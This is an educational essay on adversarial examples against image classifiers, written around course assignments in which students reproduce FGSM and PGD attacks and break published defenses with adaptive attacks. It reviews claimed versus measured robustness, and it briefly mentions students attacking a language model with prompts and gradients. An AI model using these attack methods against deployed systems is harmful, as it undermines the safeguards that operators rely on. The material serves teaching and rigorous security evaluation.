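# Breaking published adversarial defenses as a course assignment

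## Adversarial examples, defenses and the shape of the assignment

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. Most research on the problem concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "dog" or "truck". Over the past decade, researchers have published a long series of defenses (models, training methods, input filters and detectors meant to resist adversarial examples), and other researchers have broken many of them. In some machine learning security courses, students reproduce well-known attacks, then choose a published defense and try to break it.

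The usual illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of that year, had classified correctly. GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon. Ordinary image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the pattern changed each value by about 1, too little to see. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the clean panda, the pattern and their sum.

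Goodfellow and colleagues used arithmetic to explain why so small a change can matter. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε, every term increases, and the sum grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If ε is 8/255 of the full brightness range, the sum moves by about 96m, as much as if 96 inputs had changed from black to full brightness. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the sum by less than 2m. The attacker finds the right signs from the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change with each input value. The software used for training already computes gradients.

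Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image that is a small distance from the original and that the model mislabels. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a wider definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, including a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag that a good vision model tagged only as "material". Coursework needs the narrow definition because the original label still holds after a small change, so a computer can score thousands of attacked images without a person labeling or looking at any of them.

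### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. A robustness claim is meaningless without one, since an attacker with complete freedom could replace the panda image with a picture of a gibbon. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense because it determines which experiments could show that the defense fails.

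Attacks are usually untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder trying to fool a face recognition system at a door must be identified as someone who has access, so being mistaken for a stranger doesn't help. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photo collection with a thousand classes, because an untargeted attack could succeed with a trivial error, such as labeling a German shepherd as a Doberman.

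An attacker's changes to an image are limited by a distance measure and a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change allowed under that measure. Most papers use ℓ∞ (read "L-infinity"), the largest change to any single value in the image. Another common choice, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, treated as lists of numbers. Two ℓ∞ budgets have become customary, and both appear in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the budget is 8/255, so a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MNIST budget can be larger because each pixel records little beyond ink or no ink. A budget above 0.5 would be too large because, as Mądry and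 colleagues point out, the attacker could then turn any picture into a uniform gray square, which no classifier can read.

These budgets are conventions, and researchers have criticized them for different reasons. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors caught nearly all the images that a standard set of attacks produced at that budget. Goodfellow would make ε as large as possible without changing the true class, and regards the exercise as a toy game for basic research with little bearing on practical security. Carlini and colleagues grant that the game is artificial but defend it on the grounds that a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The dispute matters little to a student, who has to use the budget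 in the defense's own paper. If that paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, an attack under ℓ∞ may teach something useful, but it doesn't count as a break. To break the defense, the student has to show that accuracy under attack is far below the claimed figure within the defense's own threat model.

The last thing to specify is what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker uses the model's internals, including its weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only the model's outputs or a substitute model trained to resemble it. Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defense may still keep a small secret, like a cipher's key, if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random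 numbers for each image qualify, but Carlini and colleagues explain that a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### Why an ordinary test is not enough

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, defines robust accuracy strictly as the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so evaluators run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. Here, "robust accuracy" means that measured share. It is an upper limit on the strict value, since a better attack might find errors that this one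 missed.

The CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 shows how much the choice of attack matters. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step in the direction that raises the model's error. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and, after each one, moves back into the allowed region if it has left it.

| Attack at ε = 8/255 | Accuracy of the same model |
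|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated robust accuracy by ten points. Models have improved a good deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024, with an average clean accuracy of 87.49% and an average robust accuracy of 53.44% at the same budget. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Roughly one image in four is therefore still open to attack, and the model's clean accuracy is about six points below that of the best undefended model.

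Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* shows that an ordinary test can be turned into an adversarial one by changing a single expression in a few lines of code. Instead of the test images, the model receives the output of an attack that takes both the images and the model as inputs. This small change in the code makes a large statistical difference. An ordinary test estimates an average, and a few thousand randomly drawn images are enough to estimate it well. A robustness test has to find the worst result for each image among all the allowed changes, and random sampling is a poor way to do that. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately and can exploit it repeatedly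 once it is found.

Athalye and colleagues describe an asymmetry in which one successful attack is enough to show that a defense can be bypassed, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A low robust accuracy, honestly measured, is therefore enough to show that the defense fails, but a high one may only mean that the evaluator used the wrong attack.

### Three families of defense

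Published defenses mostly fall into Bunzel's three groups: robust training, detection, and purification of the input.

Robust training changes the model itself, mainly through adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as two nested optimizations, an inner search for the change that increases the model's error most and an outer search for weights that keep the resulting error low. The choice of training examples matters a great deal. In the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, an ordinary MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. But FGSM is a weak attack, and later work, including the CIFAR-10 model in the table above, trained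 against PGD instead.

Detection leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a test for suspicious inputs, which the system refuses to classify. One such method from 2018, local intrinsic dimensionality, flags inputs whose distances to their neighbors seem to follow an unusual pattern. The detector will also reject some unaltered images, so Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve that shows how accuracy on unaltered images falls as the detector grows stricter. The attacker's altered image now has to both fool the classifier and get past the detector.

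Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. In the notation of Athalye and colleagues, the defended model is f(g(x)), where f is the classifier and g is a filter that returns nearly the same picture. The filter can be as simple as JPEG compression, or it can be a second neural network, as in PixelDefend (2018), which searches near the input for an image to which its model of natural pictures assigns a higher probability. Many filters include rounding or random steps, which disrupt the gradients that attacks rely on. The defended model can then appear robust even when adversarial examples still exist, a problem known as gradient masking.

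Not every defense fits a single category. Some papers combine a filter with adversarial training, and others rebuild part of the network. For example, the k-winners-take-all defense of 2020 replaces a standard component with one that keeps the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defense has been completely specified, using knowledge of how the defense works and restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker may design a new attack.

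A 2023 homework from National Taiwan University has students run an unmodified FGSM attack on a picture of a dog, compress the result with JPEG, check whether the label is still wrong, and explain why compression can defend against the attack. This is a reasonable lesson about that one attack, but the attack isn't designed to account for compression. Athalye and colleagues had already bypassed JPEG compression in 2018 with an adaptive attack, which applied the compression when running the model and treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. A student who stops after the homework would learn that JPEG compression works, without seeing that it fails against an adaptive attack.

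An adaptive evaluation needs attacks designed for the specific defense, not just more of the existing ones. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, is still the standard tool for comparing models (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), and it is an excellent first test. But its attacks were tuned on earlier models, so Croce and colleagues, who use it for their leaderboard, also invite adaptive attacks from outside. Reusing an attack that broke a different defense is a subtler mistake. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found it common among thirteen defenses from leading conferences. Almost all of the papers proposing them had reported adaptive attacks of their own, yet attacks built for each defense broke all thirteen.

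### The two stages and the hand-in

In stage one, students reproduce standard attacks on a classifier. In one task from the University of Idaho's *Assignment 1*, for example, students use FGSM to make the model label 249 test photographs of churches as gas pumps. They run the attack at seven perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 80/255 and report the percentage of images that receive each label. These exercises teach students the tools, and the answers are more or less known.

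In stage two, the student takes a published defense, confirms its reported numbers, works out why the standard attacks fail against it, and designs an attack that fits. National Taiwan University's *Homework 1* (2024) covers part of this task. Students alter CIFAR-100 images by up to 8 steps per pixel to lower the accuracy of five models from a public collection, some of which may have preprocessing defenses in front of them. However, students have no specific published claim to refute, and they aren't told which defenses they face. Carlini's *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (2020) shows the full task, keystroke by keystroke, as an expert breaks a defense that was about to appear at a major security conference. The recording lasts two and a half hours, and a student should expect to need far longer. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial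 on attacking k-winners-take-all, is an easier place to start.

For the hand-in, the checklist that Carlini and colleagues wrote for researchers who evaluate defenses adapts well. A complete submission contains:

- the defense's threat model and its claimed robust accuracy, taken from the paper, with the student's own reproduction of the clean and robust figures beside them;
- robust accuracy under the standard attacks and under the student's adaptive attack, on the same images and at the same budget, plus a curve of accuracy against ε;
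- the settings of every attack, the code, and the altered images themselves, so that a grader can check the distances and labels without rerunning anything;
- a written account of why the standard attacks failed, what the student tried, and which attempts went nowhere.

Students can easily skimp on the last item, the record of what they tried. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers on broken defenses typically print only the final, successful attack, so readers never learn how anyone found it. They suspect this is partly why later evaluations fell short. The record also gives a student whose attack fails something to submit. A failed attack does not show that the defense is sound, but the grader can see from a careful record which explanations for the failure the student tested and ruled out.

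## The record of broken defenses: claimed and measured robustness

Past results favor a student who tries to break a published defense. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly re-tested batches of published defenses with attacks designed for each one, and measured robust accuracy far below the published figures. How they chose each batch matters, because results for defenses picked for looking weak would be little evidence about the others.

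### Ten detectors, 2017

Early attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so several groups turned to detecting them, which seemed easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined the ten methods in the first seven papers on detection. Three methods trained a second neural network to tell altered images from natural ones. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The other four ran statistical tests on the images or checked how the classifier responded to blurring or added randomness.

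Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier as if they didn't know a detector was present. Any detector should pass this test, yet six of the ten did much worse than their authors had believed. They then designed an attack for each detector, with full knowledge of how it worked. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the detectors used the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier as input and caught 99% of the examples that FGSM and another simple attack produced. Carlini and Wagner tried a stronger attack that was not designed to evade detection. The best detector they could train caught 81% of those examples and rejected 28% of natural images. When they targeted the classifier and the detector together, they fooled both. The average ℓ2 change they needed rose from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still too small to see.

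In a second case, a detector relied on a quirk of MNIST that its designers mistook for a property of adversarial examples. Adversarial examples on MNIST looked unusual under principal component analysis. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the edges of the images, where the pixels of natural digits are almost always exactly 0 and the attack had made some slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such empty border.

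### The ICLR 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues examined nearly all the defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading machine learning conferences. They left out two papers that offered mathematical proofs of robustness and one that claimed only black-box security, which left nine. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's own design spoiled the gradients that attacks follow. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

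Thermometer encoding, one of the six, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The paper that introduced it combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. In the same paper, adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, a sign that the 80% figure was too high, since an attacker with full access to the defended model should do at least as well. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% by substituting a smooth approximation of the encoding when computing gradients. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding had made the model worse, probably because the model was trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

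Another defense resized each image at random and padded it with zeros before classifying it. The paper reports 32.8% accuracy under an attack on a small, fixed set of resizings and paddings, and calls an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random resizings and paddings at each step of their attack.

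The partially broken defense was Defense-GAN, which replaces each MNIST digit with the closest picture an image generator can produce. The attack succeeded 45% of the time. The two defenses that withstood attack were both forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues. The other had a much lower claimed accuracy, about 16% at half the usual budget, and Athalye and colleagues could not meaningfully reduce it.

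### Thirteen defenses with adaptive attacks, 2020

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The thirteen defenses they studied came from papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose defenses that clearly illustrated an idea and took only one defense per idea.

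The attacks got past all thirteen defenses, sometimes with very little effort. One defense trained several networks to differ from one another, in the hope that an image that fooled one would not fool the rest. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01, measured with attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. Also running the attack for 250 steps reduced it to 10%, repeating the attack three times from different starting points reduced it to 7%, and adding a different kind of attack reduced it to zero. Most of the drop came from attack settings that would have been easy to change in the original evaluation.

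Other defenses lost only part of their claimed robustness. Mixup inference blends each image with randomly chosen others and averages the network's predictions. The Mixup Inference paper reported about 57% accuracy under its own adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues measured 43.9%. The same network scored 42.5% without the blending, so nearly all the remaining robustness came from its adversarial training.

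Tramèr and colleagues thought one team had done everything right, and at first expected its defense to survive. The defense used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. Their new attack still reduced the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%. The original attack had been weaker because its loss function rewarded changes that didn't help to fool the model. The teams behind twelve of the thirteen defenses replied and confirmed that the new evaluations were accurate.

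### Defenses that optimize at test time, 2022

An ordinary network performs the same computation on every image. A newer group of defenses, called adaptive because they adjust to each input, runs an optimization for each image, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. For each defense, they also measured the underlying network without the extra step, a comparison that many defense papers had lacked.

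All nine papers overstated their defenses' robustness on CIFAR-10. The largest drop was from a claimed robust accuracy of 65.07% to a measured 12.6%, for a defense whose underlying network reached 7.7% on its own. Another defense dropped from 51.02% to 3.7% and took 518 times as long as its underlying network to classify an image. A third had a claimed accuracy of 79.2% and a measured accuracy of 66.6%, the same as the network without it. Four of the nine defenses weakened networks that were already robust. The strongest evidence for the approach was a purifier that added robustness to a network that had none. Its measured accuracy was 33.7%, compared with a claimed 69.71%, and it required 176 times as much computation.

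One of these numbers comes from a faulty test of SODEF, a defense that adds a layer that solves a differential equation. In part of the original evaluation, adversarial examples were created on the plain network and fed to the defended one. The examples came from AutoAttack, which returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial example or when the network already gets the image wrong. Because the plain network was fairly robust, most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues repeated this transfer test with AutoAttack, SODEF scored 60.9%. With images that an attack had altered, it scored 52.2%, slightly below the plain network's 53.9%.

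### From 2024 to 2026

*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, May 2024) describes a defense that one of the top computer security conferences had just accepted. The defense paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, but an attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same gray square, so no classifier can exceed 10%. It also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one, which would make the attack less effective than leaving the images unchanged. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code, and accuracy fell to zero. The defense's developers then added a component that their paper had not described, and another one-line change broke that version. Carlini broke their third version by disabling a single line.

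A less obvious case is the defense "Ensemble everything everywhere", which makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. In the paper that introduced it, changing an image until the model classified it as a cat produced something that looked like a cat, a property researchers had previously seen in robust models. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024) trained the defense with the released code and first reproduced an accuracy of about 62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. An adaptive attack using only known techniques reduced this to 11%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the attack reduced accuracy from 48% to 14%.

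Recent re-evaluations have concentrated on purifiers built on diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise step by step. To attack such a purifier properly, the attacker has to follow the gradient back through every step, and storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. Evaluators have often used approximate gradients instead. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) says that this can weaken the attack and overstate robustness, and offers a way to compute exact gradients without using so much memory. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two independent re-evaluations of diffusion purifiers with similar robustness figures, 46.84% and 45.83%, both below the original estimates.

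CLIPure, a defense published at ICLR 2025, cleans an image by repeatedly adjusting it with the help of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. The paper reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 of 91.1% for one version and 88.0% for another. In May 2026, *TARO* reported 0.0% for both. The purifier computes a gradient at every adjustment, and the programming library PyTorch by default treats that gradient as a fixed number. An attack that keeps this default cannot account for how a change to the input would alter the cleaning. When the TARO researchers kept the full chain of calculations, the apparent robustness disappeared. They were proposing a competing purifier, so they had an interest in the result, but they explain the error in enough detail for a student to check it.

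*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes the treatment of gradient masking as "still evolving" because no single procedure covers every kind of defense. Privacy research has a similar problem. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defenses meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images, and finds that attacks with simple adaptive changes recover much more than the fixed attacks used to test those defenses. Some defenses for language models have also held against fixed attacks but failed once attackers adapted to them.

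### Claimed and measured accuracy

The table sets the original claims beside the later measurements for nine defenses. All the figures assume a white-box attacker and an ℓ∞ budget.

| Defense | Dataset and budget | Claimed | After adaptive attack | Why the original evaluation failed | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Encoding in discrete steps blocked the gradient, and the substitute attack was weak | Athalye and colleagues |
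| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | Authors thought an attack on the whole system impractical | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | Attack covered only a few fixed random choices | Athalye and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | Attack stopped too early | Tramèr and colleagues |
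| Mixup inference | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | Attack averaged finished perturbations, when it should have averaged gradients at each step | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50% | 32% | Attack did not average over the defense's randomness | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62% | 11% | Randomness and the method of combining predictions masked the gradient | Zhang and colleagues |
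| CLIPure, cosine version | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.1% | 0.0% | A software default cut off part of the gradient | *TARO* |

The 62% for "Ensemble everything everywhere" is the reproduced figure. The paper claimed 72%, using larger models and longer training that were not released. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, did worse than the same network with adversarial training alone, which kept over 40%.

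The causes in the table are mostly ordinary mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that evaluators already had the tools they needed but weren't applying them carefully, and Zhang and colleagues reached the same conclusion four years later. This is encouraging for a course because students don't have to invent a new kind of attack to break a defense.

### Why evaluations keep failing

While working on the thirteen defenses, Carlini expected to find that the field had improved. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) gives a mixed answer. Only three of the thirteen papers lacked a serious adaptive attack, a big change from earlier years. But the defenses failed in much the same way as before, usually because they made it hard for an attack to follow the gradient. Their designers knew about this danger and had argued at length that their results did not depend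 on it. Carlini blames three things for these failures.

Evaluating robustness is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning who have never had to think like an attacker. Experts get it wrong too. The first version of the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", by a team that included Carlini and Tramèr, produced changes up to ten times larger than the budget allowed. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the output of the previous stage instead of from the original image. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's authors, found the bug. The corrected attack still broke the defense, but the bug is a good reason for students to check the altered images with a separate program.

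The second cause is a shortage of expert reviewers. Carlini estimated that the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences each received 50 to 100 papers proposing defenses. If 75 of them are flawed, and each has a one-in-twenty chance of getting no reviewer who can spot the flaw, three or four could be accepted through luck alone. The impossible MNIST figures in the 2024 paper suggest that the problem also affects security conferences, where one would expect reviewers to be more suspicious.

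The third cause is that authors have little to gain from breaking their own work. Someone who breaks a defense after spending six months on it has a negative result, which is hard to publish. Carlini doesn't accuse authors of deliberately running bad tests, but strong attacks take time to develop, and authors have little reason to spend that time when reviewers don't require it. Carlini thinks reviewers also add to the pressure by favoring defenses that claim high accuracy under every threat model over modest ones that address a narrower threat.

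Re-evaluations almost always lower the claimed robustness, but that doesn't prove that incentives are to blame. A weak attack overstates robustness whatever the evaluator's motives, so honest difficulty would produce the same pattern. Better evidence for the third cause, incentives, is that some of the missed tests took little effort and no special expertise, such as running an attack for 250 steps instead of ten. Coursework at least reverses the incentive, because a student gets credit for finding an attack that the original evaluation missed.

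### Does the record give a failure rate?

People who break defenses may choose ones that look breakable, which would make the record exaggerate how often defenses fail. This clearly happened in some cases. Carlini attacked the 2024 defense because its published numbers were impossible, so it shouldn't be treated as a randomly chosen case. Successful breaks are probably also more likely to enter the record than failed ones, because a researcher who spends a month attacking a defense without breaking it has little to publish.

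The objection is weaker against the larger studies. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven detection papers to appear, whatever their quality. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defenses by hand, but they report every defense they initially selected, and they picked some because the original evaluation looked thorough. The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to a fair count, because Athalye and colleagues included every defense at the conference that met their criteria. But one of the seven that failed was local intrinsic dimensionality, and its developers told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended it as a defense.

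Seven failures out of nine is also a small sample to generalize from. The nine defenses came from one year of one selective conference, and even if they were a random sample of all defenses, the usual 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 40% to 97%. The record therefore supports the limited conclusion that acceptance at a leading conference and an adaptive attack by its designers are poor evidence that a defense works, but it does not establish a failure rate for defenses in general.

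RobustBench lists models that held up alongside models that failed. As of April 2026, its CIFAR-10 list at 8/255 contained 98 defended models, none published after 2024. For each model, it gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. The second figure is more than one percentage point below the first for only four models, all of which add an unusual component to the network. One uses SODEF, two use an add-on called MeanSparse, and the fourth uses k-winners-take-all, with accuracy falling from 18.5% to 7.4%.

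The count is low partly because of the leaderboard's rules. Croce and colleagues explain that RobustBench generally excludes models with zero gradients, models that use randomness and models that optimize during classification, which are the types that have most often misled evaluators. Some models may also lack a lower figure because no one has tried hard to find one.

### What has held up

Adversarial training has the best record of any empirical defense. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model under their 20-step attack. RobustBench now lists the released model at 44.04%, so years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure by less than two points. Later researchers have improved on the method with larger networks and more training data. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from 2024, was trained with an additional 300 million synthetic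 images and has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-100 model has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy.

Bunzel gives 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. This is higher than 73.71%, but it is an AutoAttack figure for a network with MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. RobustBench also reports an adaptive attack that computes gradients using a smooth substitute for MeanSparse, and the ranking changes under that attack.

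| Adversarially trained network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, the add-on appears to improve all three networks by one to two points. Under the adaptive attack, all three do slightly worse than they did without the add-on, though they remain among the most robust on the list. A student who attacks a defense of this kind should report the network's accuracy without the add-on, because a drop from 75% to 73% would otherwise look like a failed attack.

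Certified defenses have also held up within their stated guarantees. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer for a particular image. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and the best known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so no future attack within the same budget can lower the result by more than 0.4 points. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, often a thousand or so, and takes a vote. Its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Both kinds of guarantee cover only the distance measure and budget that the proof specifies, so an attack that uses a different kind of change does not contradict them.

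Zhang and colleagues list adversarial training, certification and randomized smoothing as the approaches that have worked, and they briefly hoped "Ensemble everything everywhere" would be a fourth. Some purifiers are still candidates. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defenses that compress an image with a neural network and classify the reconstruction. One compressor kept 78.84% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 0.98% when the attacker trained a second network to stand in for it. Compressors designed to produce realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. Attacks on them worked about as well with the true gradients as with any substitute, which suggests that these compressors were not merely masking their gradients. At a budget of 16/255, however, the substitute sometimes worked better, which may be a sign of masking.

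The purifier proposed in *TARO* is another open case. The paper reports 87.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the strongest version, under an attack that follows the whole cleaning process. That is well above any figure on RobustBench, as CLIPure's 91.1% was a year earlier, and the purifier deserves an equally determined attack from someone outside the project.

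## How courses set the work, and what students are known to learn

Published defenses have mostly failed because of choices their authors made in testing, such as how long to run an attack or which gradients to follow. Courses differ in how many of these choices they leave to students. Some ask students to fill in a few missing lines of an otherwise working program, while others have them start from a research paper and decide what to test and when to stop.

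### Standard attacks with the code supplied

In ECE 432, Princeton University (2026) gives beginners a heavily guided assignment. Students work in pairs on two notebooks, which combine explanations with code that runs on Google's servers. The instructors assume no earlier coursework in machine learning, so they supply most of the attack and defense code and leave small gaps for students to fill using ideas from the lectures. Students also vary the settings and answer questions about the results. In the image notebook, they attack a small network, then complete and run PatchGuard, a published defense against attackers who can change one patch of an image however they like. In the other notebook, they attack a language model with their own prompts, then with gradients, and finally with attacks developed on a smaller model.

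A beginner can get from an attack to a working defense this way without spending days installing software. But the assignment ends before a robustness evaluation. A student can hand in the notebook once PatchGuard is running, without asking how an attacker who knew about it would respond. Princeton encourages students to modify the code and try more advanced attacks, but doesn't require it.

Students do more of the work in the University of Idaho's *Adversarial Machine Learning Homework Assignment 1* (2023). They train a classifier on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and run FGSM and PGD against it on 200 test images. Training the classifier earns 40 of the 100 marks, and the untargeted and targeted attacks earn 30 each. The instructor estimates 35 to 80 minutes of computing time in total. Students also have to explain exactly what a perturbation of 8/255 means, including which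 distance measure it uses. This is a useful check because students can run an attack from a software library without knowing how it limits the perturbation.

The library also lets students leave the attack's settings at their default values. This does little harm when the network is undefended, since almost any attack can fool it, but it can make a defense that fails completely look robust, as the ten-step attacks on the ensemble diversity defense did.

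Other introductory assignments cover similar ground. *Projet IA* (Vérine and Delattre, 2025), at Paris Dauphine University, has three sessions of about three and a half hours each, which take students from attacks on a linear model through FGSM and PGD to adversarial training. OVGU AI Lab, in Magdeburg, has students attack their own models and then try adversarial training.

### Students who build the defense

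In the University of Idaho's *Adversarial Machine Learning Homework Assignment 3*, students train a classifier to identify which of ten artists made a painting. They attack 100 test images with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change needed to alter the label. They then apply adversarial training and measure the new model's accuracy on the images they attacked earlier. To earn full marks, a student who trained on FGSM examples needs more than 50% accuracy on the FGSM images, and the same rule applies to PGD.

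Students made those images to fool the old model, and nobody attacks the new one. The score therefore measures how well an old attack transfers, the same fault that inflated one of SODEF's results. The instructor also accepts training on FGSM examples, because generating PGD examples for 2,500 images takes 40 to 80 minutes, so some students will test a weak defense with a weak attack. Students earn full marks for high robust accuracy, so testing harder could only lower their marks. Researchers who test their own defense before submitting it for publication have a similar incentive to avoid harder tests.

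This would be easy to fix. Students could run the same attacks again on the adversarially trained model, which should take 10 to 20 minutes by the instructor's estimate, and report both figures. They would then see how a transferred attack differs from a white-box one. The Idaho course covered gradient masking at least by the following year, when *Lecture 7 Defenses against Evasion Attacks* (Vakanski, 2024) discussed shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients, but the 2023 homework gives students no masked gradients to find.

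Vérine and Delattre give students more opportunity for this kind of testing. After the set exercises, students develop their own analysis of defenses. One suggested topic is how the strength of the attack used in training compares with that of the attack used in testing. A student who chooses this topic will have to attack a defended model repeatedly and explain why the results differ.

Boenisch (2025) describes a course at CISPA, a German security research center, in which pairs of students submit a trained model and the instructors attack it, grading it on clean and adversarial accuracy. Because the instructors choose the attacks, students can't rely on a weak test, but they also get no practice in choosing attacks that test a defense well. A model that masks its gradients could still score well unless the instructors adapt their attack to it.

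### Attacking an undisclosed defense

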